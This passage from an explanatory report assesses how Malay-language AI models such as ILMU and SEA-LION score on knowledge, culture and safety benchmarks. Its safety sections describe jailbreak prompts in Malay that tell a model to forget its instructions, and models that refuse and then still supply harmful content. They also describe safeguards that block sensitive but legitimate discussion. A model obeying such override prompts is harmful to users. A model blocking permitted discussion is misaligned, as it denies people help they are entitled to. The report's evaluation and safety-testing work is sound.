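Chan Chee Seng of Universiti Malaya told Wong in September 2025 that ILMU had scored 87.2 per cent on MalayMMLU, ahead of GPT-5, GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. He did not give the other models' scores. ILMU's score is 2.2 points, or about 540 questions, above GPT-4o's 2024 result. The test is large enough that this lead is unlikely to come from chance alone, but a different prompt or way of reading the answers could produce a gap that large. Some of the teachers' answer keys may also be wrong, which matters more as scores approach 100 per cent.

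GPT-5 has since been replaced, and there seem to be no public MalayMMLU scores for the leading models of late 2026. The result is therefore evidence, at most, of how ILMU compared with other models in 2025.

The figure for ILMU-Nemo-30B, which YTL adapted from Nvidia's Nemotron, is harder to interpret. Kamil reported a "23% improvement" on MalayMMLU but did not give the starting score or say whether the gain was relative or in percentage points. If the original model scored 60, a relative gain of 23 per cent would raise its score to about 74, and a gain of 23 points to 83.

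Yasir Mohd Mustafah of the International Islamic University Malaysia welcomed the creation of a Malay test, but told The Sun that ILMU's result was like "a student marking their own exam". According to YTL Power International's *YTL AI Labs Releases the First MalayMMLU*, Chan, who also led the university's work on ILMU, and Foong Chee Mun, the chief executive of YTL AI Labs, co-led the test's development.

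Yasir's comparison is slightly unfair about the marking. Teachers wrote the questions and answers, software does the scoring, and the team published both the questions and the code, so an outsider with access to ILMU's API could repeat the test. The greater worry is that a developer with its own test can keep adjusting a model until the score improves, even without training on any of the test questions.

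ILMU may also have been trained on some of the test questions or close variants, though this is an inference and nobody has shown it. Chan said the training data includes "curriculum-aligned content" from primary and secondary school subjects, and MalayMMLU draws on practice questions for the same curriculum. GPT-5 may have been trained on the test questions too, since they have been public since 2024. YTL could largely settle whether ILMU was by searching its training text for the questions and publishing the result.

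A model trained on the school syllabus should do especially well on a test of it, even if the training data included none of the test questions. That is useful for the homework tool Cikgu ILMU, whose quizzes follow the same syllabus, according to SoyaCincau's *Cikgu ILMU* (2026). A high score is weaker evidence for the broader claim that ILMU understands Malaysians. MalayMMLU has no essays and leaves out dialects such as Kelantanese, so it can't test YTL's claims about dialect or Manglish.

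### What happens without answer choices

Multiple-choice tests can also make a model look better informed than it is. Hew, Low and colleagues (2025), in *MyCulture*, wrote 1,326 questions in Malay about Malaysian arts, dress, customs, entertainment, food and religion, each in two versions, for a total of 2,652. One of them gives four statements about food:

1. *Nasi lemak* usually comes with sambal and egg.
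2. Satay comes from Thailand.
3. People often make *rendang* for festivals.
4. Traditional *kuih* (cakes and sweets) are popular only in Sabah.

In the ordinary version, the model chooses from four combinations of statements: 1 and 3; 1, 2 and 3; 2 and 4; or 1, 3 and 4. In the harder version, it has to list all the true statements itself, which lowers the chance of guessing correctly from 1 in 4 to 1 in 15.

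The ready-made combinations also make the question much easier. The fact that satay isn't from Thailand rules out two of them, and the fact that statement 4 is false then leaves only the correct one. A model can therefore answer correctly without using any facts about *nasi lemak* or *rendang*. Without the combinations, it would have to classify all four statements as true or false.

All 14 models did worse on the harder version, by 17 to 43 percentage points. Random guessing explains only part of the drop. If GPT-4o had guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, removing the four choices would have lowered its score by about 8 points on questions like the one above. Its overall score actually fell by 29 points.

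However, some of the fall comes from how the models write their answers. Hew and colleagues reran the harder version and required each model to reply in a fixed format that software can read easily.

| Model | With answer choices | Without choices | Without choices, fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.9 | 38.4 | 41.0 |
| SEA-LION v3, 70B | 64.2 | 37.9 | 43.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9 | 37.2 | 2.9 |
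| MaLLaM 2.5 Small | 61.5 | 19.5 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 60.0 | 31.7 | 28.0 |

MaLLaM's score nearly doubled, so much of its apparent lack of knowledge about Malaysian culture was probably trouble with presenting an answer. DeepSeek-V3's score collapsed because it did not follow the format, and SEA-LION moved ahead of GPT-4o. Because rankings can change this much with the layout of the reply, they can't support fine distinctions between models, such as a two-point lead on MalayMMLU.

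In most cases, the models also did slightly better when the instructions were in English or Chinese instead of Malay. MaLLaM Small scored 19.5 with Malay instructions and 25.6 with Chinese ones. Hew and colleagues suggest that models learn about Malaysian culture mainly through the larger languages. The difference could equally mean that the models follow instructions better in those languages.

MyCulture also comes from Universiti Malaya, and Chan is one of its authors. The team did not test ILMU, so it was not scoring its own model here, but this also means there is no second score to compare with the 87.2. SEA-LION's strong result is encouraging for adaptation, but the team did not test the Llama model it was built on, so the result doesn't show how much adaptation added.

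### Telling Malay from Indonesian

Multiple-choice tests don't measure how well a model writes Malay, and one common fault is writing Indonesian instead. *Large Malaysian Language Model Based on Mistral for Enhanced Local Language Understanding* (Zolkepli, Razak and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChatGPT occasionally slipped into Indonesian when generating Malay training conversations, so Mesolitica's developers ran the output through a translation model. Their model, Malaysian Mistral, beat GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on a test of Malay grammar. However, they had trained it on synthetic questions in the style of Malay examinations and on sentences with deliberate grammatical errors to spot, so the problem of models being prepared for such tests predates ILMU.

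Developers want to know how far skill in Indonesian carries over to Malay, because Indonesian text is much easier to find. Poh and colleagues think most of it does. They ran a standard language-identification program over MalayMMLU, whose questions are all in Malay, and it labelled 54 per cent of them as Indonesian. GPT-4 did about equally well on both groups (80.7 and 79.4), but this mostly shows that the program can't tell the two languages apart.

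*MERaLiON-TextLLM* (Huang, Vangani and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct and less hopeful result. Singapore's Institute for Infocomm Research trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama further on Indonesian, Chinese and English, with no Malay. On a translated general-knowledge test, the model scored 71 per cent in Indonesian, against 66 for Meta's own chat model, but 61 in Malay, against 65. The published scores fit a test of only about 150 questions per language, so the Malay gap is around five questions and could be chance. On the same test in Malay, GPT-4o scored 91, compared with 73 for the 9-billion-parameter SEA-LION v3 and 75 for the Gemma 2 model it was built on.

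### SEA-HELM and the Malay scores of SEA-LION 4.8

AI Singapore designed SEA-HELM to cover more than exam knowledge. *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of understanding, reasoning, translation, summarising, conversation, grammar, culture and safety. Native speakers take part at every stage. The team prefers text that people originally wrote in the language, because translations tend to keep the phrasing and assumptions of the source. When it does translate, it adapts the content. For example, it dropped instructions about capital letters because Thai and Tamil scripts don't have them.

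The original design also penalises replies in the wrong language. It multiplies a model's accuracy at following instructions by the share of its replies in the requested language. For Malay, this works only if the software can recognise Indonesian, and the program Poh and colleagues tried could not do so reliably.

SEA-HELM scales scores against chance. The usual formula is

scaled score = 100 × (raw score − chance) / (100 − chance).

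Applied to MalayMMLU, where chance is 38 per cent, it turns ILMU's 87.2 into 79, GPT-4o's 85.0 into 76 and MaLLaM's 42.1 into 7.

The suite has included Malay only since its latest update, which AI Singapore used for its *SEA-LION-v4.8 Collection* (2026). Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can score differently on the same question. To account for this, the team ran each model eight times and averaged the results. It also estimated the uncertainty from 2,000 random resamples of the questions, but its published tables give only the central figures.

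| Malay skill | Nemotron 3, 30B | SEA-LION v4.8, 30B | Nemotron 3, 120B | SEA-LION v4.8, 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 31.86 | 45.42 | 41.47 | 54.88 |
| Understanding text | 52.56 | 64.40 | 55.17 | 68.72 |
| Following instructions | 75.15 | 82.06 | 71.33 | 74.55 |
| Longer conversations | 77.73 | 75.93 | 83.37 | 81.37 |
| General knowledge | 61.58 | 53.28 | 76.10 | 80.14 |
| Published Malay total | 58.00 | 62.09 | 68.66 | 73.25 |

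Adaptation helped most with culture and understanding text, raising scores by 12 to 14 points at both model sizes. One would expect regional training to matter in these areas, which were also Nemotron's weakest apart from safety. Conversation scores fell slightly.

The smaller model also lost 8 points on general knowledge in Malay. The likely cause is forgetting, since the larger model gained 4 points and was trained on far less new text. The smaller model finished 18 points behind Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the Nvidia model that AI Singapore merged into it at the end of training. Given that gap, AI Singapore is generous in calling its Malay knowledge "competitive" with the Nvidia models.

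The published totals don't match the skill scores, probably because some figures are in the wrong rows. The larger SEA-LION's seven Malay skill scores, including text generation and safety, average 68.66, which is the total AI Singapore lists for the Nemotron model of the same size. That Nemotron's scores average 62.09, the total listed for the smaller SEA-LION. Thai and Vietnamese show similar mismatches. If the skill scores are right, adaptation raised the larger model's Malay total by 6.6 points instead of 4.6.

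AI Singapore's tables compare version 4.8 only with Nvidia's models, not with ILMU or any closed general-purpose model. They show that adaptation improves Nemotron's Malay, but not whether the adapted model matches the leading assistants Malaysians can already use. Older evidence favours the assistants. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, led the original MalayMMLU ranking, the translated knowledge test and both main versions of MyCulture. Its successors are probably better still, though that is an inference from general progress, not from Malay scores.

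A direct comparison would be cheap, because the questions in MalayMMLU total about 3.2 million characters and ILMU, SEA-LION and the leading assistants are all available to outside testers. A few hundred new questions would be more informative if people with no stake in any of the models wrote them and the questions required answers written in Malay.

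## Safety and local norms

People use "cultural alignment" for at least three aims. One is knowing local customs, for example that many Malaysians hold an open house at Eid and invite guests of other religions. Another is refusing harmful requests equally well in every language, so a chatbot that won't write a scam message in English posing as the retirement fund KWSP shouldn't write one in Malay either. The third is following local moral, religious or legal norms. Islamic law in Malaysia forbids Muslims to eat in public during fasting hours in Ramadan, so a model following Malaysian norms might decline to write a campaign urging Muslims to do so, but it should still help a Buddhist or Christian Malaysian find lunch.

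Hardly anyone objects to a model refusing equally across languages, but people within one country disagree about norms. The two aims also need separate tests. *Redefining AI safety* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, reports advice from a Professor Lam to test cultural acceptability in a familiar language before testing performance across languages. Otherwise a tester can't easily tell whether a bad answer comes from weak cultural knowledge or weak language ability.

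### SEA-SafeguardBench

Many chatbots rely partly on a safeguard model, a separate model that checks prompts and answers for harmful content. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested how well such models work in English and seven regional languages: Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. The team, from AI Singapore, Google and the Thai institute VISTEC, assembled 21,640 prompts and answers in three subsets:

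- **General.** The team took 600 prompts and answers from English safety tests, ran them through Google Translate and had fluent speakers edit the results.
- **In the wild.** Native speakers chose cultural topics from their own countries and wrote a safe and a harmful prompt about each, in English and in their own language.
- **Content generation.** The team listed things people should not do in each country and put them into templates. Some prompts request an article encouraging the behaviour, for example, and others ask how to do it. GPT-4o wrote the answers in English, and translators put everything into the regional languages.

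So only the in-the-wild prompts originally came from native speakers. For content generation, four annotators labelled each prompt and answer as safe, sensitive or harmful. The "sensitive" label covers material that might upset some people but isn't harmful, as well as cases where the annotators reached no clear majority.

The team tested 24 models: nine general-purpose models told to act as safeguards, eleven purpose-built safeguards and four commercial moderation services. ILMU was not among them. The score combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the model flags) across all possible cut-offs. A perfect safeguard scores 100. Random guessing scores about the percentage of prompts that are harmful, which varies by subset.

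The averages below are calculated from the published results of the 22 models with separate scores for Malay and Malaysia.

| Prompts | Random guessing | English | Malay |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 58 | 87.3 | 83.2 |
| In the wild, Malaysian topics | 50 | 92.4 | 88.6 |
| Content generation, Malaysian topics | 21 | 51.0 | 42.9 |

Scores fall by about 4 points on the first two subsets and 8 on the third when the language changes from English to Malay. Similarly, *Lost in Localization* (2025) reports that 13 safeguards did significantly worse on RabakBench, a set of over 5,000 examples in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

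The models did better on the in-the-wild prompts than on the general ones, so local references alone do not cause much trouble. They did much worse on content generation, where a model has to know why a request would offend. Across the region, Tasawong and colleagues report a drop of about 36 points from general prompts to these. That figure overstates the difference, because harmful prompts are much rarer in the content-generation subset and random guessing scores lower there. If the Malay averages are rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfection 100, the gap is still wide, with 60 for general prompts and 28 for content generation.

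Most of the difficulty seems to come from the sensitive cases. Annotators labelled 129 of the 215 Malaysian content-generation prompts as sensitive, and the main scoring counts these as safe. The 27-billion-parameter SEA-LION v4 scored 65.9 in English on all the prompts and 98.4 when the sensitive ones were excluded. The model could tell clearly harmful requests from clearly acceptable ones, but struggled with those on which Malaysians might disagree.

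### How SEA-Guard learned regional norms

Largely the same team then built a safeguard for the region. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, describe three models, with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters. The two smaller ones build on SEA-LION v4 models and the largest on Google's Gemma 3. Native annotators are scarce, so language models produced nearly all the training data:

1. A model writes guidelines for a chosen topic, country, type of prompt and level of harm.
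2. SEA-LION v4 uses the guidelines and an invented persona to write prompts in English and a regional language. Four models, including SEA-LION, write answers.
3. A model reasons about each item ten times and each time places it on a five-step scale from safe (0) to harmful (1).
4. Software removes items that don't match the original order, and then those that a simple word-counting program can label confidently, since they would teach the safeguard to react to particular words.

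The average of the ten judgements in step 3 decides the label. If *n*(*c*) is the number of judgements that chose step *c*, and *s*(*c*) is that step's value, the harm score is

h = Σ s(c) × n(c) / 10.

Items scoring below 0.33 count as safe, those above 0.66 as harmful, and the rest as sensitive. An item with six judgements of 0.75 and four of 0.5 scores 0.65, so it is sensitive. Changing one of the 0.5 judgements to 0.75 raises the score to 0.675, which makes the item harmful.

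This process left 870,000 items per language. Thirty-two native speakers, four of them Malay speakers, checked 100 items each and found the safety label correct in about 92 per cent. They checked only a tiny share of the data, so SEA-Guard's standard for what offends Malaysians comes mainly from other models.

SEA-Guard nonetheless beat other purpose-built safeguards on the cultural subsets. These are average scores in the regional languages:

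| Safeguard | In-the-wild prompts | Content-generation prompts | Content-generation answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard, 12B | 99.0 | 61.7 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B (Alibaba) | 98.0 | 47.6 | 71.1 |
| ShieldGemma, 27B (Google) | 96.0 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| LlamaGuard-3, 8B (Meta) | 95.6 | 44.1 | 65.2 |

The comparison leaves out general-purpose models used as safeguards. In the earlier SEA-SafeguardBench results, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 65.3 on content-generation prompts, higher than SEA-Guard, but only 63.9 on the answers. Gemma 3 is more than twice SEA-Guard's size, so SEA-Guard may be the better choice for a company that must check every message cheaply. SEA-Guard's developers also wrote the test and used the same three labels in training, which probably helped its scores.

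SEA-Guard also does well at protecting users equally across languages. On general prompts, the largest version scored 95.9 in English and 93.6 in the regional languages, although its training data focused on cultural topics. When the team added ordinary safety data in early experiments, the cultural scores fell.

### Regional training without better safety

A general-purpose model can learn more about a region without getting better at recognising harm there. SEA-HELM now includes SEA-SafeguardBench as its safety task. In Malay, the 30-billion-parameter SEA-LION 4.8 scored 24.58 on this task, below both Nvidia models used for comparison (27.32 and 28.78), even though it had improved on Malay culture. The 120-billion-parameter version scored 34.73, up from 21.35 for the Nvidia model it was built on.

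AI Singapore's report on version 4.8 gives no margins of error for these scores, so the smaller model's decline could be due to chance. Still, the training brought no visible safety gain in Malay at that size. The larger model did not improve in every language either. Its safety score fell by about 6 points in Indonesian and 3 in Filipino.

The SEA-HELM task measures whether a model can label harmful material, but a model that labels badly might still refuse to produce it. Tasawong and colleagues tested the answers of earlier SEA-LION models. On in-the-wild prompts in the regional languages, the share of safe answers rose from 72.1 per cent for Gemma 2 to 81.3 for the SEA-LION v3 built on it, and from 70.9 for Llama 3.1 to 80.9 for its SEA-LION version. But SEA-LION v4 gave slightly fewer safe answers than its base model, Gemma 3 (83.8 per cent against 84.7). Gemma 3 also judged these answers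 and may have favoured its own.

The team told three models to consider the norms of the country concerned when classifying content-generation prompts. SEA-LION v4 gained 7.3 points in the regional languages, while GPT-4o lost 1.5 and Llama 3.3 lost 2.7. SEA-LION had apparently learned something about local norms that it did not use by default.

### The joint test in Malay

Government safety institutes have also compared refusals across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The participants tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages including Malay. They did not test SEA-LION or ILMU.

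The English test had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). The institutes translated the prompts and had native speakers check the translations. A third model judged each answer, then people reviewed its verdicts, and the results used the human verdicts. Averaged across languages, people found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Every language came within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of English.

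The Malay findings are mostly descriptive. Safeguards generally worked less well in Malay than in English. Several answers began with a warning or a refusal and then supplied the harmful information. Prompts telling the model to forget its previous instructions were notably successful. Most refusals came with reasons and some suggested legal alternatives, but neither language was consistently stricter. Some answers also drifted into Indonesian, English or Japanese.

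Translation may explain part of the difference. One English prompt used "forge" for handwriting, while the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "to copy". A model that helps with the Malay prompt may be responding correctly to a more innocent request.

The automated judge disagreed with people by more than 5 per cent in six of the ten languages. Malay was not one of them, but even a low disagreement rate can include serious mistakes. If people reject 20 per cent of answers and the judge wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the total, it has missed a quarter of the failures. In Malay, the judge missed invented details, such as a nonexistent button called "Bocor" ("leak"), and sometimes checked for an exact phrase instead of the meaning. Vij and colleagues conclude that people still need to oversee such judges. Their results come from single test runs and few annotators.

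### What ILMU's makers claim

Chan Chee Seng of Universiti Malaya told Wong that filters check both the user's prompt and the model's answer, an approach he compared to Llama Guard, Meta's family of safeguard models. He said that AI safety partners, whom he did not name, help with further monitoring, and that ILMU had shown "strong resilience to unsafe prompts" on the SafetyBench test.

The interview gives no score, so readers can't compare ILMU with other models. SafetyBench, the best-known test, consists of multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. A high score would show that ILMU can recognise unsafe behaviour in those languages, but not that it refuses harmful requests in Malay.

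At its usual cut-off, Meta's safeguard model, LlamaGuard-3 8B, wrongly flagged none of the harmless Malaysian in-the-wild prompts. But its published scores imply that it caught only about half of the harmful ones in Malay, and 55 per cent in English. These results are a reason to ask for Malay figures for ILMU's filters. The filters may do much better, particularly if YTL trained them on Malaysian examples. YTL could show this by publishing results on the Malay part of SEA-SafeguardBench, with the filters on and off.

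### Nemotron-Personas-Malaysia

YTL's set of 1.35 million synthetic personas, Nemotron-Personas-Malaysia, could help outsiders test models for Malaysian users, and its licence allows free commercial use. According to Aisyah, the developers generated 150,000 base records from official statistics and expanded each into an average of nine personas. The data has 39 fields, including age, sex, occupation and personality traits. One persona is Yunus Zulkifli Arifin, a 39-year-old carpenter from Melaka with an income, a daily routine, beliefs and aspirations.

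The records follow population figures at national, state and district level. They keep groups such as the Kadazan-Dusun, Bajau, Iban and Bidayuh separate, so a bank could check whether its chatbot serves an invented Iban farmer as well as it serves an invented office worker in Kuala Lumpur. Developers can also use the personas to generate training data or to simulate users who try to provoke harmful answers. Nvidia's *Designing Nemotron Personas* says the company uses such personas in training its Nemotron models.

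Official statistics can show how many carpenters of a certain age live in Melaka, but not what they think about religion, politics or how a chatbot should behave. A language model has to supply most of those opinions, and it may rely on stereotypes. Even the demographic combinations can be wrong. Nvidia's *Nemotron Personas Dataset for locale*, which documents the Korean set, acknowledges that the developers had to treat some characteristics as independent because public data was limited. If 20 per cent of a district's people are farmers and 10 per cent belong to a certain minority, assuming independence implies that 2 per cent of the district's people are minority farmers. In reality, every member of that minority might farm, or none.

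The Malaysian persona set may lack a field for religion. Nvidia left both religion and names out of the public Indian set, though the Malaysian set does include names. Without a religion field, it would be a poor tool for testing whether a model treats Malaysia's religious communities fairly. Even with one, personas cannot consent to a norm or vote on it, so they are no substitute for asking Malaysians which answers are acceptable.

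### Whose norms count

Supporters of a national model want AI that respects a multi-ethnic, multi-religious society. Chan told Wong that such models protect a country's legal frameworks as well as its language and culture. When launching the personas, Foong Chee Mun of YTL AI Labs argued that developers need to represent Malaysia's own culture and institutions from the start. The argument has some force, because a foreign company's safety rules are not neutral, and a model built on the assumption that every Malaysian is Muslim, or that none is, will give bad advice.

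Malaysian journalists warned in 2025 that government-backed chatbots could repeat official narratives. The warning is relevant to ILMU because it has official backing, although a company owns it. Chan said that ILMU's monitoring helps it meet "local regulatory expectations". This is ordinary compliance for a bank's chatbot, but it is more worrying for a general assistant in a country whose Sedition Act criminalizes some speech about the rulers, race and religion. None of this is evidence that officials have influenced ILMU's answers.

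SEA-SafeguardBench shows how easily respect for norms can turn into suppression, even without government involvement. Its guidelines count a prompt as harmful if it encourages something taboo by law or culture. Annotators applied this label to a request for a blog post telling people in Myanmar that criticising Buddhism or religious beliefs is acceptable. They also applied it to a prompt mocking a Bangkok museum as creepy and not worth visiting. A chatbot that refused every such request would not defend criticism of religion or write a negative museum review.

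The sensitive category offers a better way to handle many of these cases. Tasawong and colleagues argue that sensitive prompts call for a cautious answer rather than a block, but current safeguards rarely make that distinction. Used as a safeguard on the Malaysian content-generation prompts in English, SEA-LION v4 flagged only 5 of the 41 safe prompts but 85 of the 129 sensitive ones. In Malay, it flagged 117 of the same 170 prompts. A company that used it to block prompts would block much legitimate discussion without intending to censor anyone.

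A useful test of ILMUchat would be to ask it and several foreign assistants the same published questions about politics, religion and the monarchy, in both Malay and English. Malaysians from different communities could judge whether each answer is accurate and includes the main opposing views, and whether each refusal is justified. They would need to repeat the test regularly because YTL can change a filter without retraining the model or telling users.
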